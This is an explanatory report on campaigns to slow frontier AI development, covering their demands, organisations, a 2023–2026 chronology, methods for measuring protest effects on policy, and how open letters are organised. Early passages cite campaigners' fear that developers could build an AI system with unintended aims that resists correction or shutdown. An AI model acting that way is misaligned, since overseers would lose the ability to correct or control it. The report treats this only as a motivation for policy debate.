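# Public campaigns to slow AI development: tactics, coalitions and effect on policy

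## What the campaigns demand and where they can have an effect

Campaigns to slow AI development try to persuade governments and companies to build the most capable AI systems more slowly, to pause building them, or never to build some of them. The first campaign to draw wide notice came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. By December 2026, campaigners had marched in San Francisco and London and walked out of classes and jobs across the United States. Two members of the US Congress had written a bill that would meet much of what the campaigners ask for, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a statement of their own. Some of these people want rules that let the industry continue, others want governments to develop the ability to slow or stop AI development without using it yet, and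 others want a whole class of AI systems banned.

### What the campaigners want to slow, and why

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose system can write software, draft a contract and search the web, while older AI programs did one job each. A demand that names a particular model quickly becomes outdated as AI improves. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and every leading company surpassed it long ago.

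Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, defines it similarly, and the Institute adds that many leading companies openly aim to build such a system within a decade. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use a broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a bill they announced in September 2026. They include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban based on their definition would cover more systems and apply to them sooner.

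The stricter demands stem from the fear that developers might build a system with aims they did not intend and then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Matilda da Rui, head of strategy at the protest group PauseAI, says in Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) that "once control is lost, it may not be possible to regain it." The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) see urgency because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems take over that research, their abilities may grow faster than anyone's understanding of them.

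Misuse requires only a capable tool and someone with bad intentions. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. She warned that without safeguards, this could make large-scale cyberattacks possible.

Unemployment is prominent among the complaints of Irreplaceable, a US campaign group that also objects to rising electricity bills and to what AI does to children. In Shaastra, Da Rui raises a less obvious worry about jobs, that people who no longer matter to the economy may stop mattering to politicians, even if the state pays everyone a basic income.

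Finally, some campaigners object to who is deciding. Irreplaceable complains that a few executives in Northern California are deciding everyone's future, and the British group Pull The Plug, in *Let People Control AI*, does not want the decisions left to governments and technology companies alone. They are arguing more for a public say than for slower development. If a company halved its speed but stayed in sole charge, that would ease the fear of losing control of AI but would not address this objection.

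### The demands, from mildest to strictest

At the mild end, campaigners accept that development will go on and want **safety rules** for it. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), asks for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm already done and prevents more. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, would require companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before building or releasing them, disclose how they build and test them, and be legally liable for the damage they cause. A law imposing those duties, with a regulator able to enforce them, would meet the demand. But if the law required proof that no company could supply before training a new model, it would work as a pause. The petition also explicitly calls for a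 temporary pause.

**Pacing** means controlling the speed of frontier development, or building the means to do so, without demanding a halt now. *Pacing the Frontier* is the main example. Its 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. According to Fortune (2026), there is not yet a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A government could satisfy the request by funding work on these tools and opening talks with other countries, without requiring any company to delay a model.

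Another demand is the **conditional pause**, a company's promise to stop if its main competitors stop too. Stop the AI Race, which marches on AI companies' offices in San Francisco, wants the head of every major laboratory to promise publicly to stop if all the others in the world "credibly" do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem this demand addresses: leading developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone. According to the group's event page, quoted by SFist (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause.

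SFist complained that the organisers had not said what a pause should accomplish. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's elegance and said he would not have joined a march against AI in general. It is easy to check whether a chief executive has made the promise. The condition attached to it is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which laboratories count as major and what evidence makes a pause credible. If one major laboratory anywhere holds out, none of the other promises takes effect.

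A **fixed-term pause** is a simpler demand, because laboratories can meet it just by stopping work for a set period. The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them. Even a successful pause ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has used the time to solve any problems.

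PauseAI's demand has no such date. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that would ultimately rest on a binding treaty, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They say that humanity should not build superintelligent systems until it knows how to keep them safe and under control. They also call the pause an instrument, chosen partly because a movement needs one clear demand. They expect an organised public to help any serious safety policy, so by their standard PauseAI could do useful work even if it never won a pause.

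A **freeze until public oversight exists** would end when a political condition is met. Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now", and the purpose of its October walkout, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), is a halt during which the public and Congress could set guardrails. Organisers of the Boston event also wanted more public participation in decisions about the technology, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to putting this demand into legal language. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. If that pause took effect, it would meet the demand, at least within the United States.

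The strictest demand is **prohibition of superintelligence**. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such a system "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports building it. Meeting this demand would require an enforceable ban in every country able to build such a system, and a way to decide when scientists agree and when public support is strong enough. The call doesn't specify who would decide either. Sanders and Casar propose a ban without those conditions, which Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes as permanent, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

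This order is rough. A freeze would stop more work today than a ban on superintelligence would, because companies under the ban could keep training any model that fell short of the definition. The ban comes last because it would be hardest to lift.

### The organisations and a short chronology

Eight bodies recur in the history of these campaigns:

- The Future of Life Institute published both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition.
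- The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a 2023 statement acknowledging a risk of human extinction from AI.
- PauseAI is a grassroots movement with groups in some 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.
- Stop the AI Race campaigns for the conditional pause.
- StopAI uses civil disobedience against AI companies. Its founders had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, expelled them in a dispute over breaking the law, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.
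- ControlAI briefs politicians and develops policy proposals.
- Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions, wants federal legislation in the United States.
- Pull the Plug is a British grassroots group that wants democratic oversight of AI. It organised a march in December 2026 with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, as Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports.

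The "AI moratorium" in the table below, which US senators rejected in July 2025, was a proposed ban on state laws about AI, not on AI development, so its defeat was a victory for people who want regulation. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, a campaigner from the consumer group Public Citizen attributed the defeat to "massive public pressure".

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
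| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | The Guardian |
| May 2023 | Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht | Goldman |
| 2024 | Former PauseAI members found StopAI | Goldman |
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws, 99–1 | AI Now Institute |
| October 2025 | Statement calls for a prohibition of superintelligence | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race rallies at AI companies in San Francisco | SFist |
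| April 2026 | Attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home; PauseAI and StopAI condemn it | Goldman |
| July 2026 | AI company employees publish a request for pacing tools | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 2026 | Irreplaceable launches | KQED |
| September 2026 | Heads of leading AI companies call for a slowdown | Fight for the Future |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Cappelletti |
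| 20 October 2026 | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally in London | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines in London | Mills |

### Four points at which a campaign can have an effect

Campaigns can have an effect at four points. The first is the political agenda, meaning the problems that legislators, ministers and journalists are actively dealing with. A campaign affects the agenda if they hold hearings or take positions on slowing AI that they would otherwise have avoided. The second is proposed rules, which are bills, draft regulations or draft treaties put forward by someone with the power to do so. The third is enacted rules, which are legally binding. The fourth is the companies' conduct, including which models they train, how fast, and what they release.

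Getting an issue onto the agenda does not by itself produce a proposal. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They argue that a politician who acts has to use political capital and confront an industry that governments want to attract, while hardly any voters write in about the subject. They had an interest in this explanation because they were raising money to organise those voters, but it is still a fair account of how a politician who agrees with a campaign can end up doing nothing.

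Proposals are also much easier to get than laws. A bill needs only a sponsor to be introduced, but passing it takes majorities in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far less sweeping measures, and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. The bill shows that its two sponsors support the idea, but it is weak evidence of support in the rest of Congress. Campaigners can also win at the proposal stage by blocking a bill or provision, as opponents of the ban on state laws did in 2025. That left states able to make their own rules but did not enact any.

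Even an enacted rule may not change what companies do. Inspectors need a way to tell whether a company is training a forbidden model, and a US statute does not by itself stop a laboratory in another country, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The rules may also come too late. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for the movement to build its base in 2026, press candidates in 2028 and secure binding regulations by 1 January 2030, more than three years after the walkout for a freeze "now". If *Pacing the Frontier* is right that automated AI research could be close, the rules could arrive after the development they were meant to govern.

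AI companies' conduct can also change without a campaign having caused it. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was restricting some frontier systems and selectively releasing others, and Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic's headquarters that July. Someone who knew only about the march and the models' unavailability could easily have connected the two.

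## How researchers measure a campaign's effect on policy

A campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a government passes an AI law a year after a large march, for example, researchers cannot observe whether the law would have passed without the march. They have to estimate this from places the campaign did not reach, periods when it was quiet, or records of how officials reached their decision.

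### Why the order of events proves little

A campaign's growth and a new law may have the same cause. For example, if a new AI model proved very good at breaking into computer networks, the news could draw more people to PauseAI's meetings and, in the same month, persuade legislators to draft a security bill. The bill would follow the campaign's growth, but legislators would have drafted it without the campaign.

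A sudden, visible harm, known as a focusing event, makes it especially hard to assign credit for a new law. Campaigners often keep proposals ready for such a moment. The law may have required both the event and the proposal, in which case it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

Organisers also choose when and where to campaign, which can bias estimates of a campaign's effect in either direction. If they have little money, they may go where legislators already seem willing to act, and their campaigns will then tend to precede laws even if they change nothing. People who organise because they are about to lose will often lose, and their campaigns will look less effective than they are.

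Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 40% chance with one, so the campaign's effect is 10 percentage points. If 100 legislatures in this position all faced a campaign, about 40 would pass the law. About 30 would have passed it anyway, so the campaign accounts for only about 10 of the 40. Activists who claimed all 40 as victories would be wrong about roughly 30 of them and couldn't tell which.

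The figure of a quarter holds only if the campaign never led a legislature to reject the law, but campaigns can provoke opposition. If five of the 30 legislatures that would otherwise have passed the law rejected it because of the campaign, then the campaign must have led 15 others to pass it to bring the total to 40. It would then account for 15 of the 40 passages, or 37.5%, although its overall effect would still be 10 points.

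Comparing these legislatures with ones that had no campaign may not give the true effect of 10 points. If organisers avoided places where the law was unlikely to pass, its chance there might have been only 15%. The gap between the two groups would then be 25 points, 15 of them due to the organisers' choice of where to work.

Random assignment would remove that problem, but there are too few legislatures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of legislatures that pass a law, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 350 legislatures in each group, and the world has fewer than 200 countries. So researchers mostly study more numerous units, such as counties, weeks or individual votes in Congress, and use the results to infer effects on laws.

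### Rain as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers look for something outside anyone's control that made a campaign larger in some places than in others. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rain to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to taxes and government spending. The movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. The places with the largest rallies may well have been moving to the right already, so comparing large rallies with small ones would mix up the rally's effect with local voters' views. Rain helps separate the two because it keeps people at home whatever the district's politics.

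Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 drier ones. They adjusted for how often each county normally gets rain in April, as well as for its population, income, racial make-up and past votes. Their method is called instrumental-variable estimation, and rain is the instrument. It works like this:

1. Measure what rain did to attendance. It lowered the share of the population protesting by 0.082 percentage points, which was about half the average turnout.
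2. Measure what rain did to the outcome. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower where it had rained.
3. Divide the second number by the first. The answer, about 12.6, is the estimated number of extra Republican votes for each extra protester.

As a formula:

*effect of protesters on votes = effect of rain on votes ÷ effect of rain on protesters*

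The division gives the right answer only if rain affected votes solely through rally attendance, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain might also have dampened the mood of those who did come, or kept reporters away. If either happened, 12.6 is too high an estimate of one more protester's effect. The second step would still be evidence that a successful rally day brought in votes.

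The study also found an effect on sitting politicians, which is closer to policy. The American Conservative Union, a pressure group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on how conservatively they vote. In 2010, scores were 3.2 to 4.3 points lower in districts where it had rained on the rallies, a difference of about one vote out of the 24 that the group counted. Democrats in dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election. But this design cannot show whether any bill passed or failed as a result, since a federal law applies equally to wet and dry districts.

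Critics have questioned the use of rainfall data. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), pointed out that neighbouring counties share their weather, so the study has closer to five or ten independent observations than 2,758. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), an economics working paper, supports this concern with simulations. When rainfall and the outcome both follow geographical trends, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time.

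Madestam and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis with rainfall from other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large. Rain on those days was presumably just as patchy, so patchiness alone probably does not explain the result. The check is less useful against the problem Mellon raises in *Rain, rain, go away*, which reviews 289 studies and lists 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction, meaning other ways weather might affect an outcome. The direction of the Tea Party result is therefore easier to believe than its size. Gelman doubts the method but also thinks protests can matter, mainly by drawing potential supporters further into politics.

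### Comparing kinds of protest

Researchers can compare two tactics within the same movement instead of comparing a campaign with no campaign. The political scientist Omar Wasow did this in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow treated a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it during the two years before a presidential election. He followed the same counties through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes the influence of county traits that stay constant.

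In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow treats the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for the movement's aims because the Democrats were by then the party of civil rights. The opposite effects are evidence against the possibility that protests simply occurred where opinion was already moving towards the movement, since gains should then have followed both kinds. However, violent and nonviolent protests also broke out at different times and in different circumstances.

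Wasow also used rain to study 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. With this method, Wasow estimated that the protests reduced the Democratic vote in nearby, mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the assassination, or after most of the protests had ended, had no detectable effect on the vote, which supports the method. However, ordinary comparisons of the same events gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, and a gap that wide can mean that rain affected votes in some way other than through the protests. Using a figure close to the smaller estimates, Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violent protests. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the runs.

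These are effects on elections, so researchers have to infer any effects on law. They also come from a very particular conflict. Another political scientist, Ryan Enos, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. An AI march has even less in common with the 1960s unrest, so experiments on disruptive protest are a better guide to how people react to one.

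### Who leads whom

Researchers with weekly records can test whether one group's attention to an issue predicts another's. Schiff (2024) did this for AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

Members of Congress together normally posted about AI 6.7 times a week. When public posting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, they made about 1.5 more posts a week, an increase of 22%. A one-standard-deviation rise in congressional posting was associated with a rise of only 2.4% in public posts. Comparing the two percentages is a little misleading, because the public posted more than 31,000 times a week and a few dozen politicians' messages could hardly have raised that total by a fifth.

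This first model also compares posts from the same week, so it can't show which group's attention changed first. Schiff ran a second model that predicts each group's posts from all three groups' posts in the previous two weeks. Public attention again predicted attention in Congress, explaining about 9–10% of its variation, but attention in Congress did not predict public attention.

Public posts about AI and the economy predicted congressional posts on the same topic. For posts about ethics, which included safety, the estimated rise was 13%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Campaigns to slow AI talk mostly about dangers, so the ethics result is the most relevant to them. Schiff's data also end more than three years before the 2023 pause letter, and people who put #AI in their posts don't represent the public well.

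Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, since an outside event could influence both the public and Congress. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a campaign predicts outcomes it shouldn't. In Wasow's data, nonviolent protest predicted the next day's front pages and congressional speeches about civil rights, but not talk of riots. Of 18 such checks, 17 came out as expected. Even a convincing result of this kind concerns only the political agenda.

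### Following documents and interviews

Researchers usually study a campaign's effect on a single law through process tracing. They reconstruct the decision from drafts, emails, diaries and interviews, and check each link between the campaign and the outcome. If campaigners say they won over a committee chair, for example, researchers check whether the chair met them, whether the chair had already promised to vote that way, and whether the final text contains wording that first appeared in the campaign's proposal.

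Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson studied the Tea Party using interviews and the online records of local groups. According to Madestam and colleagues, Skocpol and Williamson found that organisers who launched local groups had often first met at rallies. This finding shows how one day's attendance could lead to an organisation that was still active a year later, which rainfall data can't show.

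A document is stronger evidence of a campaign's influence if it would be unlikely to exist had the campaign made no difference. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the campaign was responsible for the law in the earlier example, and a researcher then finds an email in which an undecided legislator tells her staff that the campaign's phone calls convinced her to vote for it. Assume the chance of finding such an email is 50% if the campaign was decisive and 5% if it was not. The email then raises the odds that the campaign was responsible tenfold, from 1:3 to 10:3, which is a rise in probability from 25% to 77%. A press release thanking campaigners would barely change the odds, since politicians thank their supporters whether or not they made a difference.

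Interviews need the same care. Campaigners have donors to impress, and officials may not like to admit that they gave in to pressure.

### What many studies show together

Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed a decade of research from leading sociology and political science journals on whether parties, interest groups and social movements affect policy. They concluded that these organisations had an effect no more than about half the time. The true rate may be lower, because researchers tend to pick prominent campaigns and journals prefer positive findings. Burstein's later review, *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, covered every test of such theories in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018. He counted nineteen theories, most of them similar. In these theories, advocacy works because politicians care about elections.

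Lists of successes are less informative because they leave out the groups that tried and failed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, cites a count of nearly 300 US interest groups credited with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. Researchers can't calculate a success rate from that count without knowing how many other groups failed.

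The best-known evidence against public influence on policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. Then they compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people near the top of the income scale, and the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion looked influential when they examined it alone, but it had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the other two.

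Several political scientists dispute how Gilens and Page interpret their results. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the policy questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that, because the two groups' opinions overlap so much, Gilens and Page's statistical model is prone to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Gilens and Page reply that a group can get the policies it wants without having influenced them. If the middle class wins only when the rich agree, its own support has changed nothing. The two groups clearly disagree on few questions, so there is little evidence of what policy would have been without the middle class's support.

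In *Oligarchy or Class War?*, Grossmann and Isaac (2022) asked whether both parties favour the rich and business groups, or whether averaging across the parties hides a difference between them. If the parties differ, a campaign's prospects could depend on which one controls Congress.

Campaigns could still affect policy. Gilens and Page measured what people wanted, and most of those people were not campaigning for it. A campaign may also work by winning over wealthy people, experts or well-organised groups. But their result is a good reason not to assume that a favourable poll brings a law much closer to passing.

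### Why salience may change the result

Salience is how highly people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Legislators can ignore the public on an issue few voters will remember without hurting their chances of reelection, but ignoring voters' main concern gives an opponent something to campaign on.

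In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although around 60% of people in various polls said they were worried about losing control of it. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in the idea that mobilisation is missing. Their tests of which messages might mobilise people belong with the other experiments on AI messages.

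An issue can quickly become more important to the public. In polls that Wasow collected, the share of Americans naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. A study that averages over many years and issues could miss what a campaign can do in a few months.

Still, greater salience does not necessarily let the public decide the outcome. Gilens and Page studied issues that pollsters had chosen to ask about, which were probably more prominent than most, and still found that the average citizen had little independent influence. Attention also brings in opponents, and an industry that ignored a minor bill may spend heavily to fight it once it looks likely to pass.

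### Grading the evidence

There may be strong evidence that a campaign affected the political agenda and none that it affected the law, so researchers need to grade the evidence for each claim separately.

- Strong evidence is a comparison in which something close to chance decided where the campaign was larger, and in which laws or companies' conduct then differed. For a single decision, it is private records showing that the people in charge changed course because of the campaign, together with a check that no other event would have had the same result.
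- Moderate evidence includes a bill that copies a campaign's distinctive wording, an account from an official with nothing to gain by crediting the campaign, or a rise in campaigning that repeatedly predicts official action after researchers allow for outside events.
- Weak evidence includes the order of events, crowd sizes, signature totals, favourable polls, and campaigners' own claims of victory. The Public Citizen campaigner's explanation for the defeat of the ban on state AI laws belongs here until someone shows which senators changed their minds, and why.

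## Open letters and mass signature statements

An open letter requires little more than a text, a website and some well-known signatories. The Future of Life Institute was using the tactic by 2015, when it published a letter on autonomous weapons. Newspapers around the world covered its 2023 pause letter. Many organisers and signatories want something other than an immediate change in policy.

### How organisers make a letter

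Organisers write the text and then recruit prominent signers in private. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signers by two MIT students, reports that the Institute approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter in March 2023. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles backed by religious, conservative, progressive and trade union groups, also existed well before its launch. Ekō's petition supporting it, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, dates the text to 28 January 2026. The Institute announced the declaration on 4 March in a press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

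Organisers can give journalists the text and the signatories' names before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 12:01 a.m. New York time on the day the Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which suggests that the story was under embargo.

The public can then sign, and the Future of Life Institute confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration of support. These checks may explain why totals for the pause letter differ. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months. A year later, the Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), put the total at more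 than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*, and the Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives 31,810.

Finally, organisers take the names to politicians. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a 2026 petition from the Center for AI Safety and a group of popular video creators. Its organisers collect postcodes so they can send each signature to the signer's own representative. A legislator has more reason to care about 300 names from her own district than about 100,000 from around the world. The organisers also planned to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

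### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Many people can privately share a worry without it being common knowledge, because each may believe they are alone.

Suppose 100 researchers are worried about AI, but each would say so publicly only if at least 20 others did. If they have to speak one at a time, nobody starts. But if an organiser privately collects 30 names and publishes them together, each signer speaks alongside 29 others, more than the 20 they needed. The other 70 then see that enough people have spoken for them to do so too.

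One stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction published in May 2023, was to create common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks of AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute gives a nearly identical purpose for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. For this purpose, a few hundred signatories whom other experts recognise are more useful than thousands of unfamiliar ones.

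It works only if signers believe what the text says, or at least what readers will take them to believe.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. About a quarter of the recipients, 37 people, contributed, and the students spoke to 21 signers in person.

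Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Some disagreed with the text itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signer had not read the whole letter.

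These signatories all thought AI development was moving too fast and signed to draw attention to it. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others focused on governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more dependable, would have been happy with the public attention even if the pause failed.

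Most didn't share the letter's fear of catastrophe either. They talked more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

The students acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. They also did the interviews about a month after the letter came out, when no laboratory had paused, so some signers may have remembered being more sceptical than they were. Hindsight is less likely to explain Vardi's objections to the text.

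The pause letter correctly indicated that many experts wanted AI development to slow down, but it was otherwise a poor guide to what its signers thought. Many of the signers in this study did not intend their signatures as support for a six-month pause, and many did not fear extinction.

### Precise demands and broad support

A precise demand lets everyone check whether a company or government has met it, but it also gives potential signers more to object to. Suppose 80% of sympathetic people accept any given claim in a letter, and they sign only if they accept every claim. A letter with one claim would get 80% of them to sign, but a letter with five unrelated claims would get 33%. The real loss is smaller, since people like Vardi sign texts they disagree with.

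| Text | What it asks for | Time limit | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | None | None; a list of notable signers |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on what AI must never do | End of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people at launch |
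| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition | Until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Principles in five areas | Varies | 340,000 for Ekō's short version |

The pause letter was the most precise of the open letters. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Within weeks, it had clearly failed.

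The one-sentence extinction statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, along with Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. The statement did not require signatories to do anything, so an executive could sign it while believing that the best protection was for his own company to build the technology first.

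The Statement on Superintelligence is much more demanding, but it still has a wide range of supporters, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signers, but not the three chief executives who signed the sentence on extinction.

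The statement is worded loosely enough that people who want different things have signed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed because he thinks nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of it killing everyone is very low (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that the statement doesn't explain how to carry out a prohibition. Scott Alexander, another blogger, and others replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. That may be true, but a government acting on the statement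 would have to write the law itself.

The red lines call, which the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations, sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. It leaves them to decide where most of those limits should be. Governments were still some way from an agreement in September 2026, when world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' words but asked for practical solutions.

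The Pro-Human AI Declaration is longer and covers human control, concentrated power, children and relationships, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility. It includes a prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions as the 2025 statement. A long list gives a teachers' union and an evangelical group each something they care about, but each must also accept the rest. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

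A vaguely worded letter can still attract relatively few signatures. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published a letter asking leaders to take a long view of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It has 2,672 signatures, less than a tenth of the pause letter's total. Publicity and timing probably affect the number of signatures at least as much as wording does.

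Other organisers have chosen narrower targets. AI company employees asked the US government for pacing tools in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is about one company. The Center for AI Safety previously issued a warning, but its #TeamHuman now calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

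### What a signature total measures

On 22 October 2025, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, and Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800. Most of them had presumably signed before the launch. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000, and the Institute announced more than 15,000 by the end of the day. The Institute's October newsletter reported almost 65,000.

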